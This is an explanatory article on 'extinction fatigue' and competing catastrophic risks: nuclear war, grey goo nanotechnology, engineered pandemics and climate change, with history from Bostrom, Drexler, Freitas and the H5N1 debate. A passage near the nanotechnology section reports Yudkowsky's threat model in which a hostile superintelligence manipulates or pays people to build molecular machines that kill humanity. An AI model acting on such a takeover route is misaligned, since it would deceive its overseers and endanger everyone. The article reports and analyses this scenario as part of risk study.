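# Extinction fatigue: AI, grey goo, engineered plagues and climate change as competing catastrophic risks

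## What counts as an extinction threat, and how the list grew

"Extinction fatigue" is an informal term for the idea that people respond less to warnings about the end of humanity because they have heard so many. Since about 2000, scientists, philosophers and campaigners have issued such warnings about artificial intelligence (AI), self-copying nanomachines that would consume the living world ("grey goo"), plagues made in a laboratory and climate change, adding to an older fear of nuclear war. The term can refer to several quite different claims about how people react. Using it also implies that all these dangers threaten extinction, which is doubtful because many of them would kill a great many people but not everyone.

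### Three sizes of catastrophe

Extinction risk is the chance that every human being dies. Existential risk, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined, is broader. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorted dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). An existential risk is both global and terminal, where "terminal" covers extinction and any other outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" what intelligent life from Earth could become. A world war fought with conventional weapons falls outside the category because humanity could eventually recover.

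Global catastrophic risk is the loosest of the three terms. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of the research, notes that the term has no single precise definition and generally means serious damage to human well-being across the world. Every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk, but most global catastrophes would leave most people alive.

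A pandemic that killed 1% of the world's population of just over eight billion would cause more than 80 million deaths. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5%, and humanity recovered, so such a pandemic is neither an extinction nor an existential catastrophe. Whether it is a global catastrophe depends on the threshold. Baum (2009), in a review of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, reports that its editors set the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, which the pandemic easily exceeds. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster-reduction office, describe events that drastically change the course of human society or kill between 10% and 25% of its members. By death toll, the pandemic falls far short of that. The lower threshold seems more sensible, because it would be odd not to count 80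 million deaths as a global catastrophe.

If civilisation collapsed and the survivors never rebuilt it, humanity would not be extinct, but the loss would be permanent and therefore existential in Bostrom's sense. Nobody living through the collapse could know that it was unrecoverable, so calling it existential would rest on a forecast. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, which contains the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, avoids this difficulty by limiting "existential risk" to outcomes that result in human extinction. Under that definition, the same collapse would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Human extinction is the only outcome that fits all three terms, "extinction", "existential" and "global catastrophic", however they are defined.

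### From the bomb to the one-sentence statement

Bostrom thought humanity had probably faced no significant existential risk before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from the impact of a very large asteroid or comet. He counted the first atomic explosion as the first man-made existential risk because some people at the time worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still called it a risk because people have to decide using the knowledge they have, and in 1945 that knowledge left some room for doubt. The nuclear arsenals that followed were a much greater danger.

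Scientists who had helped to build the atomic bomb were among the first to organise against it. Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945, and two years later the magazine introduced the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for apocalypse (*It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). According to Sundaram and Mani, these "concerned scientists" and their successors later turned to environmental ruin, population growth, biological weapons, nanotechnology and experiments in high-energy physics. They wrote books for the general public, mostly taking one hazard at a time and tracing a simple chain from trigger to disaster.

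Bostrom's 2002 paper put the threats into a single ranked catalogue with four classes. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In a "crunch", humanity survives but never develops further. In a "shriek", an advanced successor civilisation arises but realises only a small part of what was possible. In a "whimper", such a civilisation slowly loses whatever made it worth having. Among the bangs, Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, and the possibility that our world is a computer simulation that somebody switches off third. Fourth was a badly programmed superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every kind of thinking. A genetically engineered germ was fifth and an accident with grey goo sixth. Next came a catch-all for the unforeseen, followed by physics disasters, natural disease, asteroids and, eleventh and last, runaway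 global warming.

Bostrom offered this order as a basis for discussion, not a finding. It placed nanomachines and superintelligence, neither of which existed, well above asteroids, which have very probably caused mass extinctions before. He reasoned that humanity had survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so most of the danger in the next century or two must come from things people had only recently begun to do. He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25%.

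The astronomer Martin Rees brought a similar message to a wider public in *Our Final Century* (2003), subtitled *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?* *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) brought together 25 experts on risks ranging from nuclear war and global warming to advanced nanotechnology and general artificial intelligence. Research centres opened at Oxford in 2005 and at Cambridge in 2011. Sundaram and Mani searched the Scopus database of academic literature up to 2024 and found 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk", with a steep rise from about 2010. They call the count crude, partly because writers also use "existential risk" for threats to a particular industry.

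Governments followed more slowly. The American act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk, with a report to Congress every ten years. Its examples of threats are nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change, supervolcanoes, collisions with asteroids or comets, and "emerging technologies". Its definitions name neither AI nor nanotechnology. Two years later RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which the department sponsored, covered the same threats, except that AI was the only emerging technology it included.

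The best-known attempt to put AI on the list came in between, in a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside other ...". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

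The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* does not mention climate change, although its signatories include the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock. Neither the statement nor the press release gives a reason. Readers of the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics* (2023), offered guesses. One thought that AI is more like biological and nuclear weapons than like climate change, because fewer actors are involved and the disaster would be more abrupt. Another feared that including climate change would draw attacks from the American left for seeming to belittle it, and from the right for tying AI to a cause that the right already distrusts. A third thought that many people would sign a warning about AI but would not rank it level with climate change.

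Even if climate change is unlikely to cause extinction, that alone cannot explain why the statement omits it, because the same objection applies to the two threats it does name. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins judge that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, and that a natural pandemic is very unlikely to be the main cause of extinction. The statement compares a risk of extinction with two risks of global catastrophe, and climate change would have fitted with those two.

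### The Clock in January 2026

On 27 January 2026, the Science and Security Board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set the Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The clock had stood at 89 seconds the year before (Levy, 2026, *Doomsday Clock moves to 85 seconds to midnight*). It showed 17 minutes at the end of the Cold War, and the board has counted in seconds only in recent years (Associated Press, 2026, *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight*).

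The board's main complaint was that Russia, China, the United States and other large countries had grown more aggressive and nationalistic, and were wrecking the cooperation needed to protect against every other danger. It cited three conflicts involving nuclear powers, a new nuclear arms race and the approaching end of New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. It also cited record carbon dioxide levels and climate policies it called "profoundly destructive". Its biological concerns included "mirror life" (synthetic cells built from mirror images of natural molecules), the possible use of AI to design new pathogens, state bioweapons programmes, and the decay of public health institutions in the United States. Its worries about AI itself were military use, disinformation and the repeal of an American executive order on AI safety. The board considered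 the spread of autocracy a factor that worsens the other threats, not an existential threat in its own right.

The clock's setting is better read as the board's judgment of whether governments are moving in the right direction than as an estimate of the chance of extinction. The board gives no rule for converting seconds to midnight into a probability, and midnight covers catastrophes of very different sizes.

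Set side by side, the successive lists differ less than one might expect.

| List | Nuclear war | Pandemics and biological weapons | AI | Nanotechnology | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | 2nd | 5th (engineered), 9th (natural) | 4th | 1st (deliberate), 6th (accident) | 11th |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| U.S. Code, 2022 | yes | yes | only as "emerging technologies" | only as "emerging technologies" | yes |
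| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| RAND, 2024 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

Nanotechnology went from first place to no place at all, and apparently without anybody announcing its removal.

### How threats join and leave the list

Discoveries can add threats to the list or remove them. In December 2024, scientists from nine countries warned that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and thirteen months later the Doomsday Clock statement included the danger. Researchers once thought that the eruption of the Toba supervolcano 74,000 years ago had nearly wiped out humanity, but ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that newer evidence makes this unlikely.

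A new technology can also add a threat to the list, as the bomb did. Particle accelerators raised the fear that a collision might create a black hole or some exotic form of matter that would swallow the Earth. Better reasoning then lowered the estimated risk, because cosmic rays have always collided at much higher energies than any accelerator reaches, with no visible harm. For one American collider, published estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranged from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in 50 million. The estimated risk from asteroids fell because astronomers tracked more of them. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that astronomers had catalogued only a small fraction of the hazardous bodies. They have since traced the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and the estimated chance that one of that size will hit the Earth in the next century is now about 1 in 120,000.

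Campaigns, by contrast, can publicize existing concern without a new discovery. The Center for AI Safety released its statement on AI risk on 30 May 2023 to create "common knowledge" of how many experts already took the most severe risks seriously, and the signatures did that. They give laypeople some evidence of the danger, since laypeople have few other ways to judge it, but they show only what experts believe. Bostrom suspected that fiction also affects which threats people take seriously, because a threat that makes a good film feels more plausible than a dull one. He suggested correcting for this by giving more credence to the dull ones.

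What a list includes also depends on its purpose. Bostrom left supervolcanoes out in 2002 because he thought them too unlikely to end humanity. The 2022 act names them because an emergency agency has to plan for disasters far short of extinction. Sundaram and Mani say the criteria behind the act's examples are unclear.

Finally, people can deal with a threat, and commenters on the forum announcement of the AI statement disagreed about whether it then belongs on the list. One argued that the hole in the ozone layer was not a major risk, because the chemicals that caused it had proved so easy to replace. Another replied that a risk should be judged by what would have happened if nobody had acted. The second view is better, at least for judging whether past warnings were sound, because the absence of a disaster can mean either that people heeded the warning or that it was wrong.

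### Four claims inside one phrase

The growth of the list is documented, but the idea that this growth tires people is a conjecture that combines at least four separate claims.

One hypothesis is that threats displace one another in people's minds, so that someone who begins to worry about AI worries less about the climate. Psychologists call the underlying idea the finite pool of worry. An experiment could support it by randomly assigning some people to read about AI and others to read something neutral, then checking whether the first group reports less worry about climate change. A survey in which one worry rises as the other falls would be weaker support, because the two could be changing for unrelated reasons. Worry is also different from attention. Threats may compete for space on a newspaper's front page even if readers could worry about all of them at once.

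Repeated warnings about even a single threat may also lose their force. If so, the tenth warning should move a person less than the first did, even when the source is as credible and the danger as great. To test this, a researcher would have to vary the number of warnings and hold everything else constant. Press coverage of the Doomsday Clock offers a rougher check. Coverage that shrank year after year while the clock was set closer to midnight would fit the claim, though a busier news schedule would produce the same pattern.

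Extinction fatigue may come from the failure of past warnings rather than their number. On this view, failed predictions discredit new ones, including those made by other people about other subjects. In 1960, for example, the scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that population growth would become infinite, and humanity would crush itself to death, on Friday 13 November 2026. The Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) describes a conference in Vienna to mark the date, and adds that von Foerster was not entirely serious, as the day was his birthday. The claim would gain support if people who had just learned of a failed forecast trusted the next warning less than people who had heard just as many warnings, but ones that came true. This test is complicated by the difficulty of deciding which forecasts failed. A forecaster who gives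 a disaster a one-in-ten chance has not failed if it doesn't happen, although the public may think so. Some disasters are also prevented because people heed the warning. Speakers in Vienna cited acid rain and the ozone layer as cases in which alarm led governments to act.

The last claim is that a long list of threats makes people fatalistic, meaning they believe the warnings but give up anyway. If so, people shown ten threats should think extinction at least as likely as people shown one do, but see less point in acting and do less. If they instead thought extinction less likely, that would look like disbelief, which would need a different explanation.

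The remedy depends on which of these is true. If campaigners are displacing one another, they would do well to join forces. If repetition is the problem, they should speak up less often. If failed predictions are the problem, they should state odds and conditions and admit their misses. If it is fatalism, their warnings should include something people can do. The four can also mask one another in the data. For example, a long list of threats might keep worry high but stop people from acting, and a poll that asked only about worry would then find no fatigue.

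## Grey goo and molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology, whose misuse topped Bostrom's 2002 list, still does not exist. Also called atomically precise manufacturing, it would use tiny machinery to build products by placing molecules exactly where a design calls for them. Its best-known advocate, the engineer K. Eric Drexler, also warned the public that it might destroy all life, then spent years trying to correct how people had interpreted the warning. Most of the argument is about whether such machinery could, or would, copy itself in the wild.

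### One copy every thousand seconds

The estimate of how fast a molecular machine could copy itself comes from Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler imagined an "assembler", a box with a robot arm about a hundred atoms long that picks up molecules and bonds them to a growing structure. Fast enzymes process almost a million molecules a second, so he assumed the arm could place a million atoms a second. A complete replicator would also need more arms, a tape of instructions, a device to read the tape and a simple computer. He put the total at less than 150 million atoms, then raised it to a billion to leave a margin for error. At a million atoms a second, placing a billion atoms would take 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, about as long as a bacterium needs to divide in good conditions.

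Every copy makes copies too, so the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours allows 36 doublings, which produce 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, machines. The first machine alone would make only 36 copies in that time. If their atoms were mostly carbon, the 69 billion machines would together weigh little more than a milligram. In Drexler's example, the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two, "if the bottle of chemicals hadn't run dry long before".

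That last condition matters because a machine that depends on special chemicals stops when the supply runs out. In a later chapter, Drexler warned about machines without this limit. He imagined tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days if nobody had prepared for them. He called this the grey goo problem. The machines need be neither grey nor gooey, he noted, but the name was meant to suggest that something could outcompete all life and still be less interesting than crabgrass.

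### What heat does to the timetable

The first quantitative study of the scenario came 14 years later from Robert Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. "Ecophagy" means the eating of the environment. Freitas, then at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, began with a smaller and faster machine than Drexler's, with about 70 million atoms and a copying time of about 100 seconds. He estimated that all life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg. Some 23% of that is carbon, enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of diamond-like machines. If nothing slowed them down, the time to grow from one machine to that mass would be

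t = τ × ln(final mass ÷ starting mass) = 100 s × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 7,600 seconds,

where τ is the copying time. That is a little over two hours.

Self-replicating nanomachines could not consume the planet itself, because ordinary rock contains almost no usable energy. Its natural radioactivity yields less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while designs of the time needed at least 100,000 watts. Living matter would supply both carbon and fuel, but even there some elements are scarce. The designs Freitas examined contained 4% to 8% sulphur, compared with 0.2% in the human body, and waiting for enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower. A careful designer could probably avoid most of that delay by choosing other elements.

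Distance would seriously slow the spread of machines from an accident but hardly slow an attack. Machines drifting on the wind from a single leak would take about a month to cover the globe, while machines released deliberately at a million points about 20 kilometres apart would take 40 minutes.

Waste heat is much harder to avoid. Freitas took from Drexler an estimate that building a kilogram of machine would release about 100 megajoules of heat, roughly five times the energy in a kilogram of wood. The Earth can lose extra heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates faster only if it gets hotter. The shortest possible time for the final doubling, when the machines consume the second half of the living world, is therefore

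t = E ÷ (4πR²εσT⁴ − P).

E is the heat released in that doubling, R is the Earth's radius, ε is a measure of how well the surface radiates heat, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, T is the surface temperature and P is the incoming sunlight. The denominator is the extra heat the Earth can shed at temperature T. The Earth sheds more heat if it is allowed to get hotter, so the machines can work faster.

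| Average surface temperature during the final doubling | Shortest final doubling at 100 MJ of heat per kg | Shortest final doubling at 0.1 MJ of heat per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C (about 4°C above the starting point in Freitas's model) | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100°C (water boils) | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas chose a warming of 4°C because he thought climatologists would notice it at once, and concluded that the process would then take about 20 months. That looks too short by his own method, because he calculated that the whole heat-limited phase lasts about twice as long as the final doubling, which would bring the total to more than three years.

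If the planet is to stay below 27°C, heat begins to limit the machines' growth when they amount to only 0.001% of living matter. A single machine could multiply to that point in less than two hours, ignoring the time needed to spread, but the remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months. Machines that replicated faster would show up as hot spots, so Freitas recommended continuous infrared surveillance by satellite, along with a moratorium on building free-living replicators from non-biological parts.

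The table's last column shows how much depends on efficiency. Drexler thought heat losses might in theory fall to 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, and the final doubling could then take minutes without boiling the oceans. Freitas knew of no design that could come close to that efficiency.

He also found a scenario with much less warning. "Grey dust" would consist of airborne machines that run on sunlight and build themselves almost entirely from the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. He thought such machines would be very hard to design but not impossible. The descendants of a single machine would block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it about three and a half hours later, at two days. Growth would then stop accelerating because the machines would be shading one another. The calculation ignores the time the machines need to spread, so in effect it describes a release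 in many places at once.

Freitas proposed countering grey dust with a net of fine fibres covering the whole Earth, carried by defensive machines that do not copy themselves. The system would need an 88-kilogram package at each of a million sites, roughly one per town, and each sweep of the atmosphere would take about a day. He thought more sensitive monitors could detect the dust long before it dimmed the sunlight.

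His calculations rule out Drexler's "matter of days" for goo that feeds on living things, at least if the machines are as wasteful as any design proposed at the time. But nearly every scenario in the paper ends with defenders who have already stockpiled nanotechnology as advanced as the attacker's. If the attacker developed it first, several months of warning might help very little.

### Could anybody build one?

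Freitas assumed that such machines were possible. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a Nobel Prize for discovering hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes, disagreed. In a 2001 article for *Scientific American* he wrote that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world". He argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that the fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. He thought they would also be too sticky, because atoms would bond to them and not come off. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book by Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, points out that these are objections to building things by moving molecules mechanically, not to self-copying in particular.

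Drexler replied in an open letter, and *Chemical & Engineering News* published his exchange with Smalley as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by Rudy Baum (2003). Drexler said his machines had no fingers. They would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position to react by ordinary chemistry, as enzymes do and as ribosomes do when they build proteins.

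Smalley accepted Drexler's comparison with enzymes and ribosomes, but objected that these work in water, and that water-based chemistry cannot make steel, silicon or most of the other materials that modern technology depends on. A water-based nanobot would have many of the weaknesses of a living thing, he argued, while a dry one would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries. He asked Drexler to say what that chemistry was.

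Drexler's proposed "nanofactories" would use conveyors and positioning devices under computer control, with no enzymes, cells or roaming nanobots. He argued that holding two molecules in the right position would keep them away from unwanted partners and so prevent most side reactions. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the engineer would choose other conditions or make something else. Smalley was not persuaded, and wrote that pushing two molecules together doesn't produce the desired reaction any more than pushing a boy and a girl together makes them fall in love. He suspected that the list of reactions that would work reliably this way was "a very, very short list".

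Drexler's supporters thought he had won. In a June 2004 letter, reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), he wrote that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled chemical synthesis requires water. The institute was not a neutral source, since Drexler had co-founded it, but The New Atlantis (2004) also judged that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him in the dozen years since he set out his ideas in technical detail.

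Drexler seems to have been right about fingers, since his designs had none, and about water, since chemists already deposit diamond and semiconductors from hot vapour. Smalley's "short list" is a better objection. A machine that copies itself needs a reliable reaction for every part it contains. Drexler could offer theory and simulations but no working example, and the absence of a refutation is weak evidence that such a machine can be built.

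The dispute also matters less to the question of extinction than it might seem. If Smalley was right, a self-copying nanomachine would have to work in water and would share the limitations of living things, but germs have killed a great many people despite those limitations.

### The scare, and the factory without goo

Smalley also spoke out because he feared that talk of nanotechnology's dangers would cost the field its public support. By then the talk had spread well beyond specialists. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had published a gloomy essay in *Wired* in April 2000, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) was about a swarm of predatory nanobots. In 2003 the Prince of Wales raised the subject with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and newspapers covered grey goo extensively.

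Drexler tried to calm fears of grey goo in June 2004 with "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a paper written with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. According to the Institute of Physics press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), the paper accepted that runaway replicators are physically possible but denied that large-scale molecular manufacturing needs them. A desktop nanofactory could build a second nanofactory, and the two could build two more, so production could still grow exponentially. But the machinery inside would be fixed in place, like a car assembly line, and would depend on prepared materials. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, added that such systems are also simpler and more efficient.

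Drexler had made much the same argument in print in 1991, though the press release presented it as an admission. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter of *Unbounding the Future*, which he wrote with two colleagues, compares a replicator that can live in the wild to a car that forages for fuel in the forest. Such a car would be harder to design than an ordinary one, cost more and break down more often. The chapter quotes Merkle on why bacteria make all twenty amino acids, and much else, from whatever they find. They need this ability because their surroundings are hostile and keep changing, whereas a machine in a factory gets its parts delivered. The chapter proposes never building a replicator that can use an abundant natural compound as fuel. It argues that complex new capabilities, unlike crashes and explosions, don't arise by accident.

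This is a strong argument against grey goo as an accident, and Freitas, who took the physical threat more seriously than anyone, agreed that an omnivorous replicator was highly unlikely to arise by accident alone. But the argument doesn't cover sabotage, and the same chapter concedes that if anybody could build anything, somebody would eventually build a dangerous replicator and release it, perhaps out of spite.

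The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published their joint report in July 2004. They judged self-replicating machines too far off to concern regulators and devoted most of the report to nanoparticles. Industry was already using these tiny grains of ordinary substances, but nobody fully understood their effects on health.

### From goo to arsenals

After the accidental goo scenario lost its most famous advocate, the case for worrying about nanotechnology rested on weapons. The 1991 chapter had already called abuse the chief danger and said that avoiding a nanotechnology arms race should take priority over almost everything else. A factory that can make nearly anything can make weapons, and the chapter said a country might go from a working prototype to mass production in days. It described governments as a greater concern than terrorists, who had so far made little use even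 of nerve gas, a much simpler technology.

An arms race of this kind would be dangerous even if nobody used the weapons at first. A rival could build an overwhelming arsenal before anyone noticed, so each side would have a reason to strike early. Drexler's case for research used some of the same logic. In his exchange with Smalley, he wrote that failing to develop molecular manufacturing in a competitive world would amount to unilateral disarmament. That may be true, but this kind of reasoning also starts arms races.

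The proposed remedies were regulatory. *Unbounding the Future* suggested giving the public only "limited assemblers", which could make approved products but not copies of themselves, and keeping experimental devices under stricter control. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the Foresight Institute turned ideas like these into guidelines in 1999 and 2000, after a workshop and years of discussion among its members.

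In the 2010s the few people still discussing the subject usually approached it this way. In *Radical Abundance* (2013), Drexler described factories instead of tiny robots and preferred the name "atomically precise manufacturing". The foundation Open Philanthropy reviewed the risks in 2015 and treated military uses as a central concern. It found little agreement on whether the technology was feasible or when, if ever, it might arrive. In 2018 Steven Umbrello and Seth Baum assessed the likely effects on society. They listed violence by rogue actors among the harms, along with AI, which better hardware might make more dangerous.

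Several things probably helped the subject fade. The word "nanotechnology" had been taken up by another industry, which made coatings, powders and stain-resistant trousers and had good reason to distance itself from Drexler. The New Atlantis noted that politicians in Washington still believed they were funding his vision. Arsenals built by desktop factories are also harder to picture than goo, and they depend on a technology that never produced a prototype, while AI and genetic engineering produced visible results.

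In 2004 Drexler himself complained that fear of grey goo had hampered debate and drawn attention away from strategic competition between countries. *Unbounding the Future* had raised a similar concern in 1991, describing public alertness as a scarce resource that people should not waste on illusory problems. This is very close to the idea of a finite pool of attention, but applied to risks within a single technology. Neither text offers evidence that concern about goo displaced concern about weapons, and it is at least as likely that most people would never have heard of the weapons without the goo.

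### A tool for a superintelligence

Freitas thanked several people for comments on his paper, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became one of the most prominent writers on the danger of AI. In his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky described how a superintelligence with only an internet connection might acquire physical power. It would work out how to design proteins that fold into useful shapes, order them from commercial laboratories and persuade or pay somebody to mix them. The mixture would form a crude molecular machine, which would build better ones. In a 2022 essay, "AGI Ruin", he used a similar route to show how an AI might kill everyone, this time by making "diamondoid bacteria" that live on sunlight and the elements of the air. These are much like Freitas's grey dust, except that an AI designs them.

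A hostile AI would remove some of the earlier reasons for calm. Phoenix and Drexler argued that no sensible manufacturer would build a free-living replicator, but an AI that wanted people out of the way would not share a manufacturer's reasons. Freitas expected that building an omnivorous replicator would take long and deliberate effort, but an AI might do that work quickly. Waste heat would still limit replicators that consumed the biosphere, but an attacker that only wanted to kill people would not need to consume it. Freitas calculated that about 40 grams of purpose-built machines already inside a human body could kill the person in a second.

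The chemists' objection still applies, and in one respect it is stronger. Smalley argued that a reaction follows a path through a space of very many dimensions, which makes it hard to predict from theory alone. A cleverer designer would predict better but would probably still need experiments, which take time, equipment and people who may notice what they are helping to make. People who take the scenario seriously can reply that ribosomes already build complicated molecules from coded instructions, so the first stage needs no new chemistry.

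That first stage is now much closer. It is the part of Drexler's programme that has advanced fastest, and Smalley never disputed it. In 1986 Drexler wrote that the best computer programs could not predict how a long natural protein would fold, and that some biochemists despaired of designing proteins soon. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for an AI system that predicts the shapes of existing ones. The 2016 prize went to three chemists for molecules with moving parts that do work when supplied with energy. But these are components, and most of them operate in liquid. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a machine that uses them to build dry, diamond-like structures of any complexity, let alone one that copies itself from raw materials.

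Accidental grey goo was close to a false alarm. Physics did not forbid it, but nobody had a reason to build the machine that would have to escape. It is still a poor example of a failed prediction, because Drexler was warning about what might happen if such machines existed and nobody had prepared. Cheap arsenals are better described as a deferred risk, though the delay may be permanent if Smalley's list is short.

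The argument for AI risk does not depend on nanotechnology. An AI that could invent a new branch of chemistry to kill people could presumably also design a pathogen, for which the chemistry already exists. Treating an AI's use of nanotechnology as a separate threat therefore mostly counts the danger from AI twice.

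## Engineered plagues

Unlike grey goo, infectious diseases have already killed people in huge numbers. Smallpox alone killed perhaps 500 million people in the twentieth century, about ten times the toll of the 1918 influenza. An engineered pandemic, meaning one caused by an organism that people have deliberately altered or made, could be worse, but causing extinction would be much harder than killing hundreds of millions.

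### Why disease leaves survivors

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, describe the obstacles to a disease causing human extinction, then argue that the risk still deserves attention. Such a disease would have to reach every remote population and overcome rare genetic resistance, detection, treatment and other countermeasures. Evolution may also reduce the risk. A germ that kills its host quickly has less time to spread, so natural selection tends not to produce one that is as lethal and as contagious as possible.

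Disease has occasionally wiped out whole species, mostly amphibians. The one recorded case in a mammal is a rat on Christmas Island. Some human populations have come close. The Western Abenaki of north-eastern America lost about 98% of their people after contact with Europeans, who brought several diseases at once to people with no immunity. Even that death rate, applied to the whole world today, would leave more than 160 million people alive. The disease alone would not have ended the species, though the survivors might never rebuild.

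Engineering could loosen some of the constraints that make natural diseases unlikely to cause extinction. Some natural diseases kill nearly everyone who goes untreated, and others have reached almost every community on Earth. No known disease does both, but a designer would not have to wait for natural selection to combine these properties. Isolation looks harder to overcome, because a germ that travels from person to person cannot reach an island that nobody visits, and frightened people would stop visiting.

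Someone would also have to want to cause extinction. For most of the last century at least one country had a biological weapons programme, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any country tried to build a weapon that could end humanity. Such a weapon would also kill the attacker's own population, so it would be useful only as a deterrent, although they think deterrence could tempt a government to build one in a less stable world. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons to cause extinction but lacked the ability to do so.

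In a companion article, which the Future of Life Institute quotes, the same two authors attribute "the vast majority" of global catastrophic biological risk to human agency. During the 2010s, the debate moved back and forth over whether to worry about careless scientists, terrorists or governments, each of which calls for different precautions.

### Two papers on bird flu

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made the H5N1 bird flu virus able to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. The researchers wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*,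 Fouchier announced the work at a conference as "very bad news" and described the result as probably among the most dangerous viruses anyone could make. Newspapers readily took up the story.

Both groups had submitted papers to journals. The journals turned to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government on research that others could misuse. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that nobody had previously withheld the results of publicly funded research for this reason after submission. In Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, the board's chair, Paul Keim, said he didn't like to scare people, "but the worst-case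 scenarios here are just enormous".

At this stage the debate was chiefly about terrorism. In January 2012 the US National Institutes of Health, which had paid for the work, said that the details might help "those who might wish to do harm" (NIH, 2012). *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board also worried about accidents in laboratories that tried to repeat the experiments, but that this concern was secondary at first.

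The board changed its mind in March 2012. After considering revised versions, it voted unanimously to publish one paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The NIH's director, Francis Collins, and the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, agreed the following month, and Collins said that the information had "clear value", according to The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt*. Meanwhile, 39 influenza researchers, including the two groups' leaders, had agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

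Censoring a finished paper was a poor way to control the danger, because the viruses already existed, many people had read the drafts, and the board had no legal power over the journals. In February 2013 the US health department moved the decision to the funding stage by setting conditions for its support of certain H5N1 experiments. Epstein thinks the most important condition is that scientists should not make a virus that could never have arisen naturally, and calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. Studying such a virus offers little protection, because the only likely source of an outbreak is the research itself.

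### The funding pause

In 2014 the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported a series of safety lapses. Staff had shipped live anthrax instead of inactivated samples, contaminated a mild flu culture with H5N1, and found vials of smallpox virus that should have been removed or destroyed 35 years earlier. None of these incidents involved enhanced pathogens, but it was hard to argue that ordinary laboratories would be more careful than two of the most respected institutions in American medicine.

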